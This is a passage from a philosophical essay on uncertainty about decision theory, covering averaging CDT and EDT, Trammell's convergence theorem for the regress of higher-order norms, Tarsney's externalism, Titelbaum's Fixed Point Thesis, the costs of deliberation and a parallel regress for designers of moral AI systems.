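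Averaging evidentially causes an extra problem in ethics. Moral theories usually have no meaningful zero, so adding 30 to every value in the column where fish matter should change nothing. If the woman in the restaurant uses her overall credences, the lentils stay 5.6 ahead. But suppose she uses her credences given each act, and her credence that fish matter is 2% given that she orders the fish and 37% given that she orders the lentils. Before the change, the fish was ahead by 1.56 to 1. Afterwards the lentils are ahead, because the fish gets 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.16 and the lentils get 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 31 = 12.1. So to average evidentially, she has to compare how good an act is under one theory with how good it is under another, as well as comparing the differences in value between acts. Someone unsure between CDT and EDT can do this without trouble, because the outcomes have the same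 utilities under both.

### What is special to decision theory

The difficulties with missing numbers and with the meaning of a credence therefore affect both kinds of uncertainty. The questions of whether and how to average also arise in ethics, but there a person can often set them aside. Someone who is unsure whether fish matter morally may be quite sure of causal expected utility theory, and can then use it to handle her moral uncertainty. She can't do this if she is unsure about expected utility theory itself or about the causal version of it.

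MacAskill and colleagues mention another difficulty that is largely special to decision theory. Philosophers who recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness often distinguish two senses of "ought". The correct moral theory determines what a person *morally* ought to do, while her credences help determine what she *rationally* ought to do. But CDT and EDT are already theories of what a person rationally ought to do, so if CDT is correct and meta decision theory favours one box, she rationally ought to take both boxes and also, in some sense, rationally ought to take only one.

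An altruist may be able to avoid this by combining her moral view with each decision theory. She would then be unsure between two moral theories, such as causal and evidential utilitarianism, and could reserve "rationally" for what she should do given that uncertainty. Someone who only wants the million for herself can't use this solution, and MacAskill and his colleagues leave the general question open.

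How hard it is to handle uncertainty about decision theory depends heavily on which theories a person takes seriously. Suppose she divides her credence between causal and evidential decision theory, and her choice tells her nothing about which is correct. Her problem is then easier than most problems of moral uncertainty, because she can average the two theories' evaluations of her options without favoring either theory, and both use the same utilities. If she also takes maximin seriously, she has a reason to doubt the averaging. If she takes an updateless theory seriously, she no longer has an obvious common scale for comparing the theories' evaluations.

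## Does the regress of theories about theories come to an end?

The woman with 85% credence in expected utility theory and 15% in maximin averaged across the theories and valued the toss of a coin for $100 at $42.50, so she should have preferred it to a certain $40. But she may be as unsure how to combine the theories as she is how to value the toss. Suppose she is 85% confident that she should average the theories' values and 15% confident that she should use the lowest. The toss is then worth $42.50 by the first method and nothing by the second, which gives a weighted average of about $36.13, so she should now take the $40. Another round of the same doubts lowers the toss's value to about $30.71.

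Her choice therefore depends on how many times she takes her doubts into account, and there is no obvious place to stop. If she is unsure about decision theories, she needs a higher-order theory. If she is unsure about that theory, she needs another one above it, and the same doubt can arise at every level. In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), Tarsney regards this regress as a threat to the whole search for norms for people who are unsure about norms. Unless she is certain of something at some level, it is hard to see how she could reach a reasoned decision.

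### Trammell's convergence theorem

The economist Philip Trammell proved in 2019 that the regress can settle on a definite value for each act even if a person is never certain of any theory at any level. Level 0 of his hierarchy contains the values an act might have, depending on the state of the world. Level 1 contains decision theories, each of which turns those possible values and their probabilities into a single value. Since the person doesn't know which decision theory is correct, she has a new list of possible values, weighted by her credences in the theories. The theories at level 2 turn that list into a single value, and so on.

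Trammell assumes that all these values are on one scale, on which differences have a definite size. His theorem has five further conditions:

- The person gives credence to only finitely many theories.
- Each theory is *complete*, meaning that it yields a value for every act, whatever the list of possible values.
- Each theory is *continuous*, meaning that slight changes to the values on the list change the result only slightly.
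- Whichever theory is correct at one level is correct at every level. Trammell calls this the *Analog Principle*.
- If none of an act's possible values at some level is below x, and at least one is above it, the act is worth more than x. The same holds in the other direction. This is the *Dominance Principle*, and it implies that the act's value lies strictly between the lowest and highest values on the list, unless they are equal.

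Suppose an act is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The table shows what happens if a person divides her credence equally between two rules at every level. The cautious rule sets an act's value halfway between its average and its minimum.

| Level | Averaging / cautious rule | Averaging / minimum | Minimum / maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 2.5 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| 2 | 3.75 / 3.13 | 2.5 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
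| 3 | 3.44 / 3.28 | 1.25 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| 4 | 3.36 / 3.32 | 0.63 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| Limit | 3.33 | 0 | None |

Averaging and the cautious rule both meet all the conditions. The gap between the values they give shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both values converge to 10/3.

The minimum is complete and continuous, but it breaks the Dominance Principle because it always equals the lowest value on the list. Trammell calls such rules *stubborn*. His theorem as stated doesn't cover a person who divides her credence between averaging and the minimum, but he points out that the proof still works, with slight changes, if all the stubborn rules are stubborn in the same direction. For her, the upper value keeps falling while the lower one stays the same, and the act ends up worth 0.

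At every level, the minimum rule values the act at 0 and the maximum rule values it at 10. So after any number of levels, the person is left where she started, with an even chance that the act is worth 0 and an even chance that it is worth 10. Adding some credence in averaging wouldn't help, because the range would still run from 0 to 10.

A few levels without stubborn rules would close the gap. Suppose that at every tenth level she is unsure only between averaging and the cautious rule. Level 10 would then narrow the range to between 2.5 and 5, the minimum and maximum rules at levels 11 to 19 would leave it unchanged, and level 20 would narrow it again. Trammell finds this somewhat encouraging, but it is hard to imagine why someone who takes the minimum seriously at level 9 would dismiss it at level 10.

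### Why the values converge

The proof tracks the lowest and highest values that the theories give an act at each level. By the Dominance Principle, the lowest value rises from level to level and the highest falls, unless the two have already met. They can't cross, so each approaches a limit.

Suppose the lowest and highest values had different limits, say 2 and 4. At high enough levels, the theories' values would come as close as we like to some list that runs from 2 to 4. By the Dominance Principle, applying the theories to that list would give only results above 2, the lowest being perhaps 2.1. By continuity, applying them to any list close enough to it would also give only results above 2. But then the lowest value would have passed 2, its supposed limit, so the two limits must be the same.

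This argument works only if the theories are the same at every level. Otherwise, the compromise at each level might close a smaller fraction of the gap than the one before. If one level narrows the remaining gap by a quarter, the next by a ninth, the next by a sixteenth and so on, a gap of 10 will keep shrinking forever but never fall below 5.

Trammell's second theorem deals with such cases by continuing past the finite levels. If a gap remains after all of them, a person can still have views about where in the gap the value lies, such as at the midpoint. Those views belong to level ω, the first level after all the finite ones, and doubts about them lead to level ω + 1. In this longer hierarchy, she needs only the Dominance Principle and finitely many complete theories at each level for the gap to close. Suppose instead that the lowest value approached a limit below the highest value. Some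 sequence of levels would bring it as close to that limit as we like. But some level comes after every level in the sequence, and there the lowest value would have to be above its own limit, which is impossible.

MacAskill's thesis contains an apparent counterexample, in which a person alternates between two acts forever. Act A is better than act B by 1 with probability 18/23, and B is better than A by 4 with probability 5/23. The person has 18/23 credence in expected value and 5/23 in a rule that takes the square root of each advantage before averaging. B is ahead by 2/23 on expected value, while A is ahead by 8/23 on the square-root rule. Multiplying these numbers by 23/2 gives the original problem with A and B exchanged, and the next round exchanges them back.

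Trammell replies that she may not rescale the values between levels, because a theory's value for an act is meant to be what the act would be worth to her if she knew the theory was correct. He also rejects the square-root rule, since its results depend on the choice of unit. Under this rule, an advantage of $4 becomes $2, but the same advantage written as 400 cents becomes 20 cents. Both replies seem right, but they show how much the theorem relies on a common scale.

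Trammell leaves out the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory by assuming that a person's act gives no evidence about the state of the world. The regress is often harmless in that dispute, since someone who is sure that she should average usually gets the same result from the causal and evidential averages. The regress is harder to stop when the disagreement is about risk, because the same disagreement arises again at every level.

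### Is a limit a reason to act?

At every finite level, averaging puts the act's value slightly above the limit of 10/3, and the cautious rule puts it slightly below. The limit is the only number that lies between these two values at every level, so anyone who accepts that the act's value must always lie between them is committed to 10/3. She can find it by summing the series, without working through infinitely many levels.

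The limit's authority therefore comes from the Dominance Principle, and she has to be certain of that principle. Trammell concedes that people may rarely or never be certain of it. Someone with any credence in maximin can't be certain of it, because the principle rules maximin out.

She could retreat to a weaker principle, that an act's value is never outside the range but may be at either end. This principle is compatible with maximin and much harder to doubt, but it gives stubborn rules enormous influence. Suppose she has 99% credence in averaging at every level and only 1% in the minimum. Averaging values the act worth 0 or 10 at 5 at level 1, 4.95 at level 2, and less than 0.01 from level 620 onwards. She should then prefer an act certain to be worth 0.01. In the limit, the original act is no better than one certain to be worth nothing, although it can't turn out worse and has an even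 chance of turning out much better.

Trammell considers results like these deeply counterintuitive. They are a good reason not to base the choice on the limit. At each level the woman gives the minimum only a little weight, but it ends up determining the result because she applies the same small doubt repeatedly.

Her doubts might instead shrink at higher levels. If her credence in the minimum is 1% at level 1 and halves at each further level, the value given by averaging settles at about 4.90. The minimum still gives 0, so the range never closes and Trammell's criterion yields no answer. But 4.90 seems a sensible value to act on, because almost all her credence at high levels is in averaging. So convergence doesn't guarantee a sensible answer and may not be needed for one.

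Tarsney adds that many theories people take seriously don't meet the conditions. Someone who follows whichever theory she has most credence in doesn't compromise between theories. Many moral theories are incomplete or don't assign numbers. An agent with unlimited reasoning ability should give some credence to infinitely many theories, whose values for an act may have no upper or lower bound.

### Eliminating acts one at a time

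A person usually needs to know only which act is better, and she may find that out long before the values converge. Suppose she must choose between the act worth 0 or 10 and an act certain to be worth 3. At level 1, averaging favours the risky act and the cautious rule favours the certain one. At level 2, both favour the risky act, and no later level can reverse this because the range of values only narrows. If the certain act is worth 3.3, the two rules don't agree until level 4.

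The philosopher Andrew Sepielli hoped that something like this happens in general. Each time a person considered her doubts at a higher level, she would permanently rule out at least one act. If she had finitely many acts to choose from, the process would end.

The regress ends for the woman with the coin. At level 2, the toss is worth $42.50 on one rule and nothing on the other, so it is still a candidate. At level 3, it is worth $36.13 or nothing, both below $40, so it drops out. This gives her a principled reason not to stop at level 2, where the rules still disagree. But the procedure is as vulnerable to stubborn rules as the limit is. Even if she had only 1% credence in maximin, the toss would drop out at level 24.

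Tarsney (2019), in an early draft of *Metanormative Regress*, considers a more modest version of Sepielli's hope, that the set of acts that might be permissible never grows as a person moves up the levels of theory. Even so, the set may stop shrinking while it still contains several acts. Each of them is then permissible on some theory she gives credence to, but that is no reason to think that any particular one is permissible. If, for each act, she has some credence at every level in a theory that permits it, no act is ever eliminated. The person torn between the minimum and the maximum would be in this position when choosing between the act worth 0 or 10 and a guaranteed 5.

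Sepielli has also suggested that a person can reasonably act on a norm as long as her doubts about it stay in the background. Sepielli can play a chord on a guitar without thinking about which string is which, even though he wouldn't bet his life on his memory of the strings. On a banjo, he has to work it out. As Tarsney reports, Sepielli admits that this explains how people can act while uncertain, but not why they are justified in doing so. He concludes that everyone eventually takes a leap of faith, and that it is better to take it at a higher level than a lower one.

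The woman with the coin could then take averaging on trust at the highest level she has time to consider. She can follow this advice, but she will toss the coin if she stops at level 2 and take the money if she stops at level 3, and it isn't obvious why stopping at the higher level should be better. Tarsney objects that on this view nobody is ever fully rational. He thinks this is plausible for people but not for an agent with unlimited reasoning ability.

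### Norms that bind people who doubt them

The regress starts from the assumption that a person can't act on a norm she doubts without further support. Tarsney argues that this assumption leads to an absurd result. If every norm applied only to people who accept it, someone who doubted a norm could act on it only with the support of a higher-order norm. But claims about norms are so hard to establish that she ought to have at least slight doubts at every level, so she could never rationally do anything. Tarsney concludes that at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe about it, a view called *externalism about norms*. His argument concerns an agent who has no special insight into which norms are correct but can reason without limit, so a lack of time can't explain her failure to reach a norm she can act on.

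His second argument is that people can be wrong about what rationality requires. Suppose a norm applied only to people who were at least 50% confident that they had to do what it requires. Someone who was 47% confident that she was required to toss the coin could then infer with certainty that she wasn't, which can't be good reasoning. Any general account of rationality also has to cover people who reject it. Tarsney quotes Weatherson making the same point, that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist".

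Externalists disagree about which norms have this status. Weatherson thinks first-order norms do, which here means the correct decision theory itself. The woman should toss the coin if expected utility theory is correct and take the $40 if maximin is correct, however confident she is in the other theory. On his view, there is no further question about how to handle her uncertainty, so the regress never begins. But she can't use this answer tonight, because she doesn't know which theory is correct.

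Tarsney's main objection to Weatherson, which Tarsney considers all but decisive, uses a case by the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. We can fill in the details as follows. A woman can either deliver a sealed parcel or leave it. She gives equal credence to two moral theories. On either theory, delivering the parcel is worth +1 if it holds what that theory favours and −2 if it holds what the other favours, and leaving it is worth 0. She knows that whoever packed it knew the correct theory and chose contents that it favours. She is therefore certain that delivering it is worth 1. But if she ignores her uncertainty about the theories, as Weatherson recommends, she has to evaluate the parcel by whichever theory is correct, with a 50% credence in each of the possible contents. Delivering it then has an expected value of −0.5, so she should leave it.

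He therefore gives the special status to a single second-order norm, a version of the *enkratic principle*. In its simplest form, the principle requires a person who is certain that one act is best to choose that act. Tarsney's general version requires her to maximise expected choiceworthiness, even if she doubts that norm. In the parcel case, this correctly gives 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for leaving it.

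In the 2019 draft, Tarsney compares this answer to Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a tortoise. The Tortoise accepts A and "if A, then B", but won't accept B until Achilles adds the premise "if A is true, and 'if A, then B' is true, then B is true". The Tortoise then demands another premise, and so on. The usual moral is that a rule of inference is something people use, not one more premise. In the same way, a person can follow the enkratic principle without first establishing it. Tarsney notes that the parallel is imperfect, because the Tortoise never doubts the rule.

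An obvious objection is that it seems strange to call someone irrational for following excellent evidence against maximising expected choiceworthiness. Tarsney answers that rationality consists in responding well to one's beliefs about reasons for and against acts. A belief that an act is irrational isn't a belief about such a reason, which is why beliefs about rationality, unlike beliefs about morality, don't affect what a person should do.

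That is a serious limitation for anyone unsure about decision theory, since decision theories are claims about rationality. If Tarsney's norm is correct, the woman should toss the coin even if she is 99% confident in maximin, because $50 is more than $40. For decision theories, his view is much the same as Weatherson's, and anyone who accepts it has to reject the earlier arguments for hedging between CDT and EDT. The norm also doesn't settle whether she should use CDT or EDT to calculate the expectation.

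Podgorski's case doesn't help her either. It works because the two moral theories assign different values to the same contents, whereas the decision theories she is unsure about use the same values for outcomes. Weatherson's position is therefore easier to defend for decision theory than for ethics.

Tarsney treats the expectation formula as a stand-in for whatever the right version of the enkratic principle turns out to be. He leans towards a weaker principle, which rules out an act only if some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. On that principle the woman may choose either the $40 or the toss, because the $40 gives her a better chance of getting at least $40 and the toss gives her a better chance of getting more.

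The 2019 draft also discusses how the regress could return if a person is unsure how to put moral theories on one scale and needs a further theory to decide. Tarsney suggests treating each possible scaling as a separate theory. For example, someone who isn't sure how much fish would matter if they mattered at all can divide her credence between a theory on which they matter a little and one on which they matter a lot. This works only if all the versions can be placed on a universal scale of choiceworthiness, and Tarsney accepts only tentatively that such a scale exists.

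### Mistakes about rationality

Titelbaum's *Fixed Point Thesis*, defended in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), holds that false beliefs about what rationality requires are always irrational, unless they result from a mistake about some ordinary fact, such as what evidence one has. Ordinary false beliefs, by contrast, can be rational if the evidence is misleading.

He argues from the premise that it is irrational to have an intention or belief while believing that rationality forbids it. To see how this supports the thesis, suppose rationality requires a person to intend to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but she believes that it forbids this. If she has the intention, she is irrational by the premise. If she doesn't, she fails to meet the requirement. So she can't be fully rational while she keeps the belief.

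Weatherson rejects the premise because of cases like Frances's. She rightly believes that she may lie to prevent a murder, but at university, brilliant Kantian professors give her strong arguments that lying is always wrong. Then a man with an axe comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks that she should lie and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that if the professors' expertise is a good enough reason to believe what they say about lying, it is also a reason to follow their advice. If she has decisive reason to lie, then she also has reason to doubt them.

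This reply is fairly convincing, but the thesis has a consequence that is hard to accept. If CDT is correct, nobody's total evidence could ever make it rational to believe EDT, and the many philosophers who favour taking one box because they accept EDT are all irrational. Titelbaum's arguments allow the thesis to be restricted to truths that are obvious or accessible enough to the person, which would soften this consequence. But the correct answer to Newcomb's problem is hardly obvious, so the restricted thesis might not apply to it.

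The thesis doesn't stop the regress in any case. As Tarsney points out, it prohibits false beliefs about rationality but allows some credence in a false theory. The woman who is 85% confident in expected utility theory may have no false belief about it. To end the regress this way, we would have to require her to be certain of every truth about rationality. Even then, she couldn't follow the requirement without knowing which theory to be certain of. Titelbaum is evaluating combinations of attitudes, and says he isn't proposing a rule for people to follow.

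### When thinking has a cost

A similar regress arises for people who know which decision theory is correct but have limited time. Thinking about her options before choosing takes a person time, so she should consider whether it is worthwhile, but considering that takes time too. Holly Smith and the economist Barton Lipman both wrote about this regress in 1991.

Lipman built a hierarchy of beliefs about ways of deciding, which continues past the finite levels as Trammell's does. An act is justified in this hierarchy once the person judges it at least as good as every alternative, including further deliberation at any level. The philosopher Hanti Lin reached a similar conclusion in 2014. On his account, deliberation has to stop after finitely many steps, and stopping is justified once further thought is no longer clearly better than acting. Neither account requires the person to know the best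 way of deciding.

This helps even someone who is unsure about decision theory. Suppose the woman with the coin could spend an hour reading about attitudes to risk, and an hour is worth $15 to her. Under expected utility theory, she can already take a gamble worth $50, and reading won't get her anything better. Under maximin, she can already have $40 for certain, and reading won't guarantee her more. So both theories imply she should choose without doing the reading, although they disagree about what to choose.

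Tarsney allows that, because thinking takes effort, ordinary people may be able to reject the premise of his regress argument that they must support every doubtful norm with a higher one. But a person's good reason to stop thinking isn't evidence for the theory she happens to be using when she stops. She will toss the coin if she stops at level 2 but not if she stops at level 3. Once she sees that her choice would otherwise depend on when she got tired, she might do better to draw lots, as Neurath advised the wanderers.

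### A regress for designers

Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, raises a parallel problem for people who design AI systems that make moral decisions. When people disagree about which decisions a system should make and which methods would produce them, designers should avoid arbitrary choices. Suppose a team is building a system to allocate a scarce drug. Some doctors want it to go by need and others by time on the waiting list. The team could have the doctors vote, but if patients object to that method, the team needs a way to choose between methods. Robinson argues that existing answers to the regress either stop too arbitrarily or are too difficult to implement, and she proposes a new strategy for designers.

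The designers' regress comes from disagreement between people, so it can begin even if nobody has any doubts. Externalism about norms therefore settles less for designers than for a single person. Even if averaging is the correct way to combine conflicting views, the designers still have to decide whether to impose it on people who reject it. Convergence would avoid imposing one side's method, but it has the same problem with stubborn rules. If each of a hundred people had an equal say at every level, one person who always insisted on the minimum would eventually determine the result.
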